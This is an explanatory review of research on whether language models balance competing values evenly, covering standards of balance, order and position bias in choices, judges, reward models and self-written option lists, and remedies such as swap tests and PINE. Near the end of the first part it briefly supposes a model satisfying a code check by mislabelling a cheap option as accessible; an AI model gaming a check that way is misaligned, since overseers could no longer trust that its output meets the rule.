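# Can language models balance competing values evenly without rules enforced in code?

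## What an even balance means and what could upset it

People use large language models for work in which values conflict, such as listing a town council's options, weighing tenants' interests against landlords', or summarizing a thousand replies to a public consultation on one page. The model divides the space in its answer among the competing views, and the reader usually cannot see how it arrived at that split. Experiments can partly establish whether models do this evenly, but the answer also depends on what "evenly" means, because several reasonable standards give different answers for the same group of people.

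### How a model produces text, and two ways to steer it

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across vast quantities of text. They then fine-tune it with supervised learning and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, so that the model can hold a conversation or summarise a document while keeping to certain norms of behaviour (Lazar and Manuali, 2024, *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*).

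When someone types a request, the trained model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Anything in the prompt (the text the model receives) can shift the probabilities, including details that a careful human reader would ignore, such as which of two options comes first. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can also produce a balanced list on one run and a lopsided one on the next.

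An instruction is a request for balance written in the prompt, which the model may or may not follow. It changes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers often put standing instructions in a "system prompt" that accompanies every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten the system prompt for its Claude models to discourage unsolicited political opinions and encourage neutral terminology. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes a "chain of command" in which its models should follow applicable instructions from the company, developers and users.

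A code-level constraint is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model. A program can shuffle a list before the model receives it, reject any reply with fewer than two options per value, run steps in a fixed order, or count votes. It does so every time, whatever the model writes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how the company's models should behave, makes a similar distinction. It leaves tasks such as blocking specific requests or monitoring for unusual activity to be handled "at a system level", partly because the model will often lack the context to decide.

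One system can use both kinds of steering. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) concerns programs that fetch documents and have a model answer from them. One component balances the documents. Another adds a paragraph to the prompt, with a warning that the material may lean one way and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. That paragraph doesn't change which documents were selected, so if they all support one side, the model has nothing from the other side to weigh.

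### Order bias, majority bias and content preference

Order bias occurs when an item's position in a list or text changes what a model chooses, writes or includes. The best-known form is first-position bias, in which the model favours the item listed first, but the direction can vary. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing résumés and picking colours favoured the first option when all the options were high quality and later ones when quality was lower.

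A model shows majority bias when it gives the most common view a larger share than the chosen standard of balance allows. It has a content preference if it still favours a value or group when order is counterbalanced. Counterbalancing means showing the same items in every order, or in a balanced set of orders, so that the effects of position cancel out on average.

Testing both orders separates a model's preference for content from its bias toward position. Suppose a model chooses between a policy that protects liberty and one that protects safety. It picks liberty in 80 of 100 trials when liberty comes first, and in 40 of 100 when safety comes first. Over both orders it picks liberty 60% of the time, so its content preference is ten points above an even split. It also shows first-position bias, picking whichever policy comes first in 70% of all trials. A researcher who ran only the first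 order would have reported 80% for liberty and greatly overstated the model's preference. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that models' lean on yes-or-no moral questions similarly follows the order of the answers and the phrasing, and does not reflect a shift in moral judgement.

These biases are easier to detect when a model chooses between given options, because a researcher can swap the options and see whether the choice changes. When a model writes the options itself, the researcher can swap only the order in which the prompt names the values. Someone then has to decide which value each option serves before the researcher can count the options for each value.

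Summarising opinions is harder still to check, because every summary leaves things out. OpenAI, in its work on measuring political bias, uses the term "asymmetric coverage" for answers that stress one perspective or omit others when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for a single side. A summary can have this fault even if every sentence in it is true. Lazar and Manuali also point out that there is no sharp line between summarising and deciding, because the writer groups similar views together and, in the extreme case, reduces many different inputs to a single output, as a voting procedure does.

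Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that any method for doing this rests on an assumption about what makes an output representative. Opinion polling is based on the assumption that a small random sample mirrors the population. Platforms such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's short statements, identify "bridging" statements, which are endorsed by people who otherwise disagree. Given the same thousand comments, a summary based on the first principle would lead with the majority's position, while one based on the second might pass over it for something milder that both camps accept.

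### Sixty people, three values, six options

Suppose 60 people are planning a public service. Forty care most about cost, fifteen about privacy and five about access for disabled users. The group asks a model to list six options.

Equal balance gives every value the same number of options or the same weight, however many people hold it. The case for this is that a list of options should show the range of considerations, and the number of people who hold a value does not settle how much it matters. The drawback is that when each value gets two options, the five people who care about access get eight times as many options per person as the forty who care about cost.

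Proportional balance gives each value a share that matches the number of people who hold it. Cost is due 6 × 40/60 = 4 options, privacy 1.5 and access 0.5. Options can't be split, so cost gets four, and either privacy and access get one each or privacy gets both of the remaining two. The usual rule gives the last place to the group with the largest fraction left over, but here both fractions are one half. Whether the five people who value access get an option therefore depends on how the tie is broken.

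Egalitarian balance chooses the output that is best for the person it serves worst. A list with no accessible options fails this standard because it leaves out anyone who needs one. Comparing other lists takes more than counting the options for each group. If everyone needs only one suitable option, a list with four options for one group and one for each of two others is as good as a list with two for each. If people benefit from having more choice, the second list is better. An option that is both cheap and accessible also changes the comparison, because it can serve two groups.

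| Options for cost, privacy and access | Standard it meets | People with no option for their value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | Equal; also egalitarian | 0 |
| 4, 1, 1 | Proportional; egalitarian if one option is enough | 0 |
| 4, 2, 0 | Proportional | 5 |

A claim of majority bias means little unless the person making it says which standard of balance they are using. Four options on cost is too many under equal balance but right under proportional balance, and five would be too many under either.

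### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed a standard called maximum equal approval in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). It counts people's verdicts on an answer instead of the options in it. Under this standard, the same percentage of people on every side of a controversial topic should say that a model's answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. The survey question asks whether the text represents a person's view fairly among others, so people can say yes without liking the text as a whole.

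In the group of sixty, an approval rate of 60% on every side would mean approval from 24 of the forty, nine of the fifteen and three of the five. Three people on the smallest side then carry as much weight as 24 on the largest. The definition also requires the highest rate that all sides can reach together, because an answer that annoys everybody would have equal rates too.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, put this into mathematical form for two sides. For a prompt x and a response y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval of each side. The Pareto frontier P(x) contains the responses that no rival can beat on one side without losing approval on the other. The response of maximum equal approval is the one on that frontier with the least imbalance:

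y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose the first of three answers wins approval from 80% of one side and 30% of the other, the second from 60% of each side, and the third from 40% of each. The rule picks the second, which is on the frontier and has equal approval from both sides. The first is also on the frontier, but it has a gap of 50 percentage points. The third has no gap, but it is off the frontier because the second has higher approval on both sides.

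Stray and colleagues note that one could also measure imbalance by the ratio of the two scores, or look only at the lower score and make it as high as possible. They connect this last approach, which is egalitarian balance applied to groups, with the philosopher John Rawls. If the frontier contains a response with exactly equal scores, it is the best choice by all these measures. When researchers have only a few responses to compare, the measures can lead to different choices. For example, a response with approval of 50% and 70% has a smaller gap than one with 90% and 55%, but the second has the higher minimum. They also allow for a version in which approval is proportional to the size of each side.

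They tested the idea on 20 divisive American policy issues with 7,434 participants. For each of 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts, they collected eight responses, five of which were the default replies of five models. They had GPT 5.4 write the other three: one for each side, and a "balanced" one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. The balanced response was the maximum-equal-approval response on 60% of the issues, compared with 15% for the next most successful response. Its average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. GPT's default reply averaged 0.60 and 0.72, respectively.

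Equal space did not always bring equal approval, though. On average, participants' approval of the balanced response was less than 10% lower than their approval of one that argued only their own side, but among conservatives on abortion it was 26% lower. The authors attribute the largest drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all.

The experiment took two sides per issue as given, but in practice somebody has to decide who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps ones that have consequences for many people, and he thinks evaluators may be able to handle only three to five groups. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from justified representation, a branch of voting theory, under which a like-minded group earns representation if it has at least n/k members, where n is the number of people and k the number of places. With 60 people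 and six places, the threshold is ten. The five who care about access would fall short of it, even though they would count equally with everybody else once included. The standard of equal approval can therefore depend on a proportional rule for deciding which groups to include.

Some critics also object that formal equality between a powerful group and an oppressed one preserves the existing order. Stray and colleagues answer that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, whose members each count for more under their rule, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. They concede that some situations may call for giving one side's approval more weight.

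### When equal space misleads

Journalists have long known that giving both sides equal room can mislead. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible or significant despite a clear consensus or clear evidence for one of them. It often comes from an honest wish to be fair, which interest groups can exploit. The tobacco industry, for example, benefited from doubt about the science without having to win the argument. A verifiably false position can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it. A language model that gave equal room to both sides of every dispute would spread this error widely.

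The reply is that the objection concerns facts more than values. Stray and colleagues studied questions such as whether to favour a carbon tax, and left out questions that evidence can settle, such as whether the climate is changing. Evidence can inform views on a carbon tax, but two people who accept the same climate science may still disagree about who should pay.

This reply works for the clear cases. But many disputes mix facts and values, as the authors say, and people also disagree about which sources to believe. Stray and colleagues expect their approval test to help because readers on each side would mark down an answer that misled them, but they present this as a hypothesis for later work. Stray gives the example of the shape of the earth. He would not want a model to hedge on it routinely, but he would want it to include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them,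 in the hope that the better case wins. Readers also mix facts and values. One participant in the 2026 study, shown a balanced answer on school vouchers, objected that the other side was simply wrong, though vouchers are a policy choice.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would move towards false balance when users voiced scepticism about science, and none did. Llama, a model from Meta, asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often as before, while Mistral's behaviour did not reliably change. This one test suggests that a developer who wants models to treat values evenly need not assume they will give up on facts as soon as a user objects.

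### Is it enough to ask?

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about how to make a model meet them. One view is that good training and clear instructions are enough. Balance depends on meaning, such as whether an argument appears in its strongest form, whether a word is loaded, and whether a minority would recognise itself in a sentence. A model can judge these things, but a program that counts paragraphs can't. Stray expects a widely used system to face thousands or millions of controversial questions, and nobody can write a quota for each one in advance, so the default behaviour has to be right. Developers can train for this. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit written character traits, one of which is to discuss politics "as objectively and fairly as possible". In Anthropic's own 2025 evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness.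 The experiment by Stray and colleagues also supports this view, since their most successful response came from a model that had only been given an instruction about format.

On the other view, balance must be enforced outside the model, because an instruction only makes balanced replies more likely, and a system that answers millions of people will sometimes produce the unlikely ones. A request for balance also competes with developers' other requests, such as being helpful or brief. Anthropic reports that models follow written principles without complications most of the time. But when researchers built more than 300,000 scenarios in which such principles clash, models responded very differently from one another to many of them, even models from the same company. Another argument concerns legitimacy. Lazar and Manuali hold that where people disagree deeply about values, language models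 should not replace fair and transparent decision procedures. Nobody can verify from a model's reply that it gave each person's view its due, the way anyone can verify a vote by recounting it.

Neither a prompt nor a quota is free of assumptions, because each reflects somebody's choice of standard. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. The practical disagreement is about how much of the balancing a mechanical rule can do. For the group of sixty, a few lines of code can reject any list that lacks an option on access. But the code needs to know which options concern access, and if the model supplies the labels, it can satisfy the rule by labelling a cheap option as an accessible one.

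## Showing a model the same two options in both orders

Researchers have tested models for order bias by asking them to choose between two options, then swapping the order and asking again. The options have included job applications, paint colours, moral qualities and chatbot replies. Models differ widely in how often the swap changes their answer.

### Résumés and wall colours

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary ran a detailed version of the test in *Fragile Preferences*, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. In one task, they told a model to act as a hiring manager and name the stronger of two candidates. In the other, they asked which of two colours was better for a child's room. An effect of order is easier to isolate with two shades of blue than with résumés, which contain many other things that could sway a model, such as the candidate's name.

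The researchers used four tiers of quality for each task. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents, starting with an outstanding candidate and then progressively weaker ones. Each model supplied its own lists of comparable colours. GPT-4o-mini put Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue in its top tier and Onyx and Obsidian in its bottom tier. Within each tier, the researchers looked for pairs in which neither option consistently won, because order should matter most when the options are close.

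Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model without order bias would choose the candidate listed first about half the time. The table gives the actual share for résumés.

| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first candidate when both were excellent and the second when both were weak. In the weakest tier, each model chose the second candidate in all 192 comparisons. In the second tier, Llama still favoured the first candidate, while the other two models favoured the second. The pattern was similar for colours. GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 98% of the time in the top tier and 21% in the bottom one.

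This makes order bias hard to plan for. A council officer who has heard that models favour the first option might list a minority's proposal first to protect it, but that could be the worst position if the model rates all the proposals poorly.

Yin and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a model compares each option with a standard it absorbed in training, so that a good option gains from being read first and a poor one loses. They don't think this explains the results with three options. When they showed three résumés in all six orders, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle candidate in 82% to 92% of comparisons in the lower three tiers. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle colour 69% of the time in its lowest tier. Llama did not show this preference, and for one set of colours it favoured both ends of the list, choosing the middle colour only 10% of the time. The researchers knew of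 no earlier report of such a preference for the middle, in people or in models.

### Order against gender and names

Gender bias, which developers already try to remove, is a useful benchmark for judging how much order matters. Yin and colleagues ran another 1,024 comparisons per model between a male and a female candidate, assigning each résumé to both in turn.

The models leaned towards women, but usually not by much. GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time at its least random setting. The order of the candidates had a far larger effect. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position 93.6% of the time when both had the same gender, and 92.8% when their genders differed. For Claude 3 Haiku the figures were 87.6% and 84.3%. Llama's rate with mixed genders is 72.3% in the main text and 86.5% in an appendix. The results for each tier fit the higher figure, but order outweighed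 gender at either rate.

Both biases can also affect the same decision. In the second tier, where GPT-4o-mini favoured whoever was listed second, it chose a woman listed first 41% of the time and a man listed first 6% of the time. Gender mattered more than order only in Claude 3 Haiku's top tier, where the model chose the woman 76% of the time when she was listed first and 66% when she was listed second. Averaged over both orders, it chose her 71% of the time, which is a content preference of 21 points above an even split. The first-position bias raised or lowered that rate by about 5 points, depending on the order.

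Counterbalancing also exposed a preference for certain names, which the researchers had not been looking for. They had used only common white American names, to avoid signals of race or ethnicity, and had given each name an equal chance to win. With three candidates at a time, each name should have won about 32 times, but Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times.

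All three models are old and small, released in 2024 as the cheap members of their families. The researchers repeated the colour test on Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2025, and found the same shift. That model chose the first colour 91% of the time in the top tier and 2% in the bottom one.

### When order hides a preference

Order bias would matter less if it only broke ties, since someone who has no preference between two equally good paints can take the first without harm. It matters more if it overrides a model's leaning towards one option. Asking the model once in each order can't distinguish these cases, because it may pick the first option both times in either case.

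Yin and colleagues separated them using temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Software divides the model's score for each possible token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. At temperature 1, the software picks tokens according to the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks the most likely token almost every time, whether that token's probability was 51% or 99%. A strong order effect can then decide every answer and hide a weaker lean towards one of the options.

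The researchers define three kinds of preference by how often a model picks option b over option a, counting both orders equally:

| | b's share at temperature 0 | b's share at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for b | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for b | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

A preference is robust if the model chooses the same option after the order is swapped, and fragile if the model does favor one option but the order can reverse its choice. "Preference" here means only a pattern in the choices, and the researchers do not claim that models satisfy the axioms of rational choice.

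Their example uses made-up scores in which option a is worth 5 to the model, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0 there is no noise. When a comes first, the model compares 5.2 with 5.1 and picks a. When b comes first, it compares 5.3 with 5 and picks b. Each option wins once, so the model looks indifferent even though b has the higher score.

At temperature 1, the first option's score also includes random noise, with every value between −0.4 and 0.4 equally likely. When b comes first, it wins if 5.3 plus the noise is at least 5, so the noise must be −0.3 or higher. That covers 0.7 of the range's 0.8 width, so b wins 87.5% of the time. When a comes first, a wins if the noise is −0.1 or higher, which happens 62.5% of the time, and b wins the other 37.5%. Over both orders, b wins (87.5 + 37.5)/2 = 62.5% of the time, which shows a lean toward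 b that the fixed bonus hid when there was no noise.

Changing the scores gives the other two cases. If b were worth 5.3, it would beat a's 5.2 even from second place at temperature 0, so the preference would be robust. If both options were worth 5, each would win 75% of the time when first and 25% when second. That averages to 50%, which means the model is indifferent.

The real models behaved much like the example. At temperature 0, they picked the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair of colours. The researchers then compared each pair 600 times at temperature 1. The models showed a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of twelve résumé pairs. Claude 3 Haiku chose a colour called Pale Linen over one called Oyster 64% of the time, a preference that order would have hidden completely at temperature 0. Llama chose one mediocre résumé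 over another 66% of the time.

Most of these preferences were small, around 53% to 57%, partly because the researchers had picked closely matched pairs. The experiment therefore shows that order can make a model choose an option it rates slightly lower, not that order would make it choose a terrible résumé over an excellent one. Small losses can still add up, because if software always lists the applicants alphabetically and runs the model at temperature 0, the same people lose every close decision.

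### How position enters the calculation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, traced order bias to two parts of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets tokens take in information from other tokens. It computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value it takes in. Leaving out position, the calculation for all tokens at once is

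H = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query, and softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that add up to one. The result, H, goes on to the next step. This formula doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, but real models add two parts that do.

Causal attention allows each token to draw only on itself and the tokens before it. When a model reads two résumés, it processes the first without information from the second, but can use the first when processing the second. Swapping the résumés changes which one is processed with information from the other. Position encoding also makes order matter, by adjusting the queries and keys according to the tokens' positions. Without it, the model would have trouble telling "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The most common version, rotary position embedding, tends to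 weaken attention between tokens that are far apart.

Wang and colleagues gave a version of Llama 3 twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared normal processing with a version that blocked attention between documents. They infer from the differences that causal attention generally favours distant text and rotary embedding favours nearby text. If so, a model could favour the beginning or the end of a list, depending on which effect is stronger.

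This explains how order can affect an answer, but it doesn't fully explain the pattern in the résumés. The same two mechanisms operate on excellent and weak candidates, so the switch between the two groups must also depend on what the model learned in training. Yin and colleagues distinguish the effect they studied, a lean towards a position in a list of choices, from a general lean towards certain parts of the input.

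### What PINE changes

Wang and colleagues used their diagnosis to build PINE (position-invariant inference), a remedy that needs no further training. Someone marks which parts of the prompt are interchangeable, such as two candidate answers or a set of documents, and PINE changes how the model processes them.

First, it lets the marked parts attend to one another in both directions, so earlier parts can use information from later ones. Within each part, attention still runs only forwards, because word order matters.

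PINE then gives the parts new positions. For each part, it calculates how strongly that part attends to each of the others, without position encoding. It treats that part as the last in the list and places the others before it, with the most relevant one closest. It ranks the options in the same way for any text that follows them, including the model's reply. These positions depend on the content of the options, so the original order no longer matters.

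Reordering the marked parts of the prompt then cannot change the result, and the researchers prove this layer by layer. If the information entering a layer doesn't depend on the order of those parts, neither does the information leaving it. A token's starting representation is the same wherever it appears, so the first layer meets this condition, and therefore every later layer does too. The proof requires both changes in every layer.

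An earlier method, PCW, also removed the effect of order, by blocking attention between the parts and giving them all the same position. This prevented the model from comparing the parts with one another as it read them, and PCW did poorly at generating text. Wang and colleagues report that PINE made models 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate at judging which of two pieces of reasoning was better. Llama 3 70B with PINE outperformed two versions of GPT-4 on one such test.

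PINE has drawbacks for anyone who wants even treatment of values. It changes the model's internal calculations, so people who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface can't use it. It also leaves content preferences in place, so a model that favours Christopher Taylor in both orders would presumably still do so. An early version even introduced a new bias towards longer parts, because the researchers ranked the parts by their total attention scores. They fixed this by averaging the scores over length.

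### Do newer models still do it?

Much of the recent evidence comes from judge models, which score or compare the output of other models. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave twelve judge models 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages. Each judge chose the better reply or a tie on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness, then repeated the comparison with the order of the replies swapped.

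On average, the judges gave the same verdict in both orders only 64.8% of the time. In 15.0% of cases they chose whichever reply came first, both times, and in 4.2% they chose whichever came second. In the remaining 16% or so, a judge called a tie in one order and preferred a reply in the other. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was the least consistent, giving the same verdict 31.1% of the time, compared with 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 83.2% for GPT-5.

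A model can look unbiased on average even if its verdicts often depend on the order of the options. Mikhailov and colleagues gave each judge a position score that is positive if it favours the first reply and negative if it favours the second. Qwen3-32B scored almost exactly zero because it favoured the first reply in some pairs and the second in others, but nearly a third of its verdicts changed with the order. The effect of order was strongest when judges assessed relevance and weakest when they assessed how natural a reply sounded.

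The study appeared in 2026, but its judges date from 2025 or earlier. It also collected only one answer per judge in each order. Because sampling is random, some verdicts would have changed even without a swap, so 64.8% probably overstates the influence of order.

*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) included some newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The researchers took 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. For each discussion, a model saw two real replies and had to identify which one had changed the original poster's mind. The order of the replies was randomised, and the successful one came first in exactly half of cases.

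Twelve of the fifteen models chose the first reply between 45% and 58% of the time (three Qwen models count twice, with and without a reasoning step). Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models chose the second reply 60% to 65.5% of the time. This effect is much smaller than in the hiring study, perhaps partly because Zamani and colleagues tried to reduce order bias by having the models score each reply from 1 to 4 and taking the higher score as the choice. But they showed each pair in only one order, so, as with Qwen3-32B, we can't tell from an even split between first and second place how many individual choices would have flipped.

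*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) is the study closest to a conflict of values. Yazan asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities included honesty, fairness and pride. Yazan paired every quality with every other one, in both orders and under eight phrasings of the question, for a total of 31,744 responses. Yazan switched off the models' reasoning and had them answer with a single letter.

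Swapping the order of the two qualities changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Random sampling is unlikely to explain the last two rates. Random sampling would produce flips in both directions, but Claude Sonnet 5's position-bias score was 0.45, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same slot. That score is almost as large as its flip rate, which suggests that nearly all its flips favoured one slot.

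This does not mean that Claude models became worse between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5, because judging two replies to the same question is a different task from choosing between honesty and self-understanding. Many of the replies clearly differ in quality, while a model may score two admirable traits almost equally, and order can affect the choice most when the scores are close.

Tests with right answers give similar results. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer choices on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Accuracy did not change significantly for any of eight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and only five of its answers changed between right and wrong. Two small models also kept roughly the same accuracy, but 25% to 30% of their answers changed between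 right and wrong. About as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so Ku attributes the changes to randomness.

Ku did not report a shuffled test with reasoning switched off, so the stability could come from the questions and doesn't establish that reasoning cures order bias. The correct answer on a logic test should be much better than the alternatives, which makes the preference for it robust, but liberty and safety may be closely matched. These reasoning models also date from 2025. The best evidence on value-like choices by 2026 models is Yazan's, and those results depended heavily on the model.

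### What swapping and averaging can fix

Anyone can run a swap test, even on a commercial model whose workings are secret. If the model picks the same option both times, the order probably did not decide its choice. If its choice changes, the user knows not to rely on it and can ask a person instead. Developers can enforce this in code by sending every pair in both orders and rejecting any choice that changes.

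Averaging is meant to recover a preference from the conflicting answers. Yazan did this by counting a flipped pair as a tie, with half a win for each quality. Order sensitivity then pulls all the scores towards 50% but should not create a false winner. Clear preferences still appeared in the baseline version, where honesty won 84.3% of its match-ups and pride won 9.7%.

Yin and colleagues argue that neither shuffling nor averaging reliably corrects the distortion. A single random shuffle only randomises which option gets the advantage. That may be good enough for a system with many users, since no value benefits every time, but the order may still have decided the answer each user receives. Averaging over both orders fails when the first option always wins, because each option then gets half the wins and the result is a tie, whether or not the model leans towards one of them.

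Their criticism applies mainly to averaging at low temperature. Their remedy also averages over both orders, but at temperature 1 and with many repetitions, so that a fragile preference can show up. This takes many queries, because even if a model were truly indifferent, one of the two options would win at least 55 of 100 trials more than a third of the time. They therefore needed 600 comparisons per pair to detect slight preferences.

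Even sampling at temperature 1 doesn't always reveal a preference. If the first-place bonus in the worked example were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the noise could never overcome it. The first option would still win every time, and b's advantage would stay hidden. Something similar happened with the résumés. In the top tier, GPT-4o-mini always chose the candidate listed first, even at temperature 1, so we can't tell from its 50–50 split there whether it was indifferent.

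Averaging also assumes that position helps both options equally. Suppose a gains 0.4 from coming first and b gains nothing, with the noise as before. Then b wins 62.5% of the time when first and 12.5% when second, an average of 37.5%. Based on that average, a would appear to be the preferred option, although b has the higher score. No study here measured how often this happens, but the résumé results show that the effect of position depends on what the options are.

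The number of possible orders grows quickly with the length of the list. Two options have two orders, three have six, the six options for the group of sixty have 720, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Wang and colleagues call the computation this requires unacceptable for long lists and offer PINE as an alternative that needs less, since it sorts the options inside a single run. A user without access to the model's internals can instead rotate the list so that each option appears once in each place. That takes six queries for six options, though it doesn't cover every combination of neighbours.

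Yin and colleagues also suggest using order bias as a warning sign. A strong lean towards the first option may mean the model rates both highly, and a strong lean towards the second that it rates both poorly. Software could send such cases to a person. But the point where the lean switches from first to second differed between models and tasks, so each model would need its own calibration, and a new one for each new version.

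All of these methods count choices from a fixed set. When a model writes its own list of options, reordering the prompt can change the list, and there is no obvious way to average two different lists.

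## Asking a model to write the list of options itself

When a user asks for six ways to run a public service, the model chooses both which options to include and which to put first. It can cover every value but always put the cheapest proposal first, or it can start with a minority's proposal and then list five that all prioritize low cost. Researchers have measured order most directly with exam questions that have one correct option, and content with open-ended requests for things like metaphors and jokes.

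### Where models put the right answer

A set of multiple-choice questions should spread its correct answers evenly over the four positions, so that pupils can't gain by always guessing B. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, tested whether models do this when they write the questions. They had ten models write 200 questions in each of five school subjects and 480 about BBC news articles, each with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3.2 3B, to Gemini 3 Pro.

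When the options were labelled A to D, where the models put the correct answer differed by model family. The Llama models favoured A in the school subjects, the Qwen and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and the Gemini models used B and C most. Almost all of the models underused D. The placement also varied by subject. Llama 3.2 3B spread its correct answers fairly evenly in biology but very unevenly in history.

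The researchers then removed the labels and asked for four answers and the text of the correct one. The table gives the share of questions in which the correct answer came first. An even spread would give 25%.

| Model | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% |
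| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 29.3% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 17.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |

Across all ten models, removing the labels multiplied the odds of a correct answer in first place by 1.76 (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 1.87). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. DeepSeek-Reasoner's odds roughly tripled, from 0.40 (28.5/71.5) to 1.23 (55.2/44.8). The percentages rose proportionally less, with the simple average over the ten models going from 28% to 39%.

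The increase was statistically significant in nine of the ten models, but not all nine ended up favouring the first position. DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 3 Pro started well below an even share of 25% and ended just under it, so removing the labels made them use the first position more evenly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one model without a significant increase, put nearly half of its unlabelled correct answers third.

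When Tang and colleagues added a sentence asking for a roughly balanced distribution of correct answers, every model distributed them more evenly. Reasoning models improved the most, and DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro showed almost no bias on the news questions, while smaller models still struggled. The instruction may not work as well for a list of policy options. A model writing dozens of questions in one reply can balance the positions across them, but someone who asks for a single list gets only one ordering.

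The researchers also used a small classifier to predict where the correct answer would go, based on the model's internal activity while the model was still writing the question. The classifier did better than chance, so the position seems to be partly settled before the model writes any options, although the researchers don't claim that this is explicit planning. They then changed that activity in Llama 3.2 3B to push correct answers from A to B. At best this moved 22% of them, compared with 8% to 10% for random changes of the same size. Sometimes the change also altered the question, for example from one about the world's largest desert to one about the largest continent.

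### What a test with right answers can show about values

Exam questions are convenient for this research because software can find the correct option and record its place. The results show that when a model writes the list of options itself, the position of the correct one is far from random, and even labelling the options with letters can change it. Many everyday lists have no letters, so the results for unlabelled lists may be a better guide to them.

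But an exam question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a writer may put down the right answer first and then invent variations on it. Ways to run a service don't divide into right and wrong like this. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would list cost, privacy or access first, or whether it tends to start with the option it rates highest or the one most people would choose.

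A test for values would need many lists, generated from prompts that name the three values in every order, and a count of how often each value came first. Before counting, someone would have to judge which value each option belongs to, and the exam questions don't require that judgement.

### Order bias in reward models

Some of a model's habits may come from its training. Developers often train a language model to write replies that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model has an order bias, training could pass that bias on to the language model.

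*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In one version, the prompt listed four possible answers in a comma-separated sentence, and the reward model scored replies that each gave one of them. Overall, four of the models scored the correct reply highest more often when its answer came first in the sentence than when it came last. The fifth, an older model based on DeBERTa, did better when the correct answer came last.

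The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject. For one of the strongest reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, accuracy differed by 24.3 percentage points between first and last place on school mathematics, by 1.8 points on a broad test of knowledge, and not at all on a set of mixed reasoning tasks. DeBERTa's gap on mathematics was 37.2 points.

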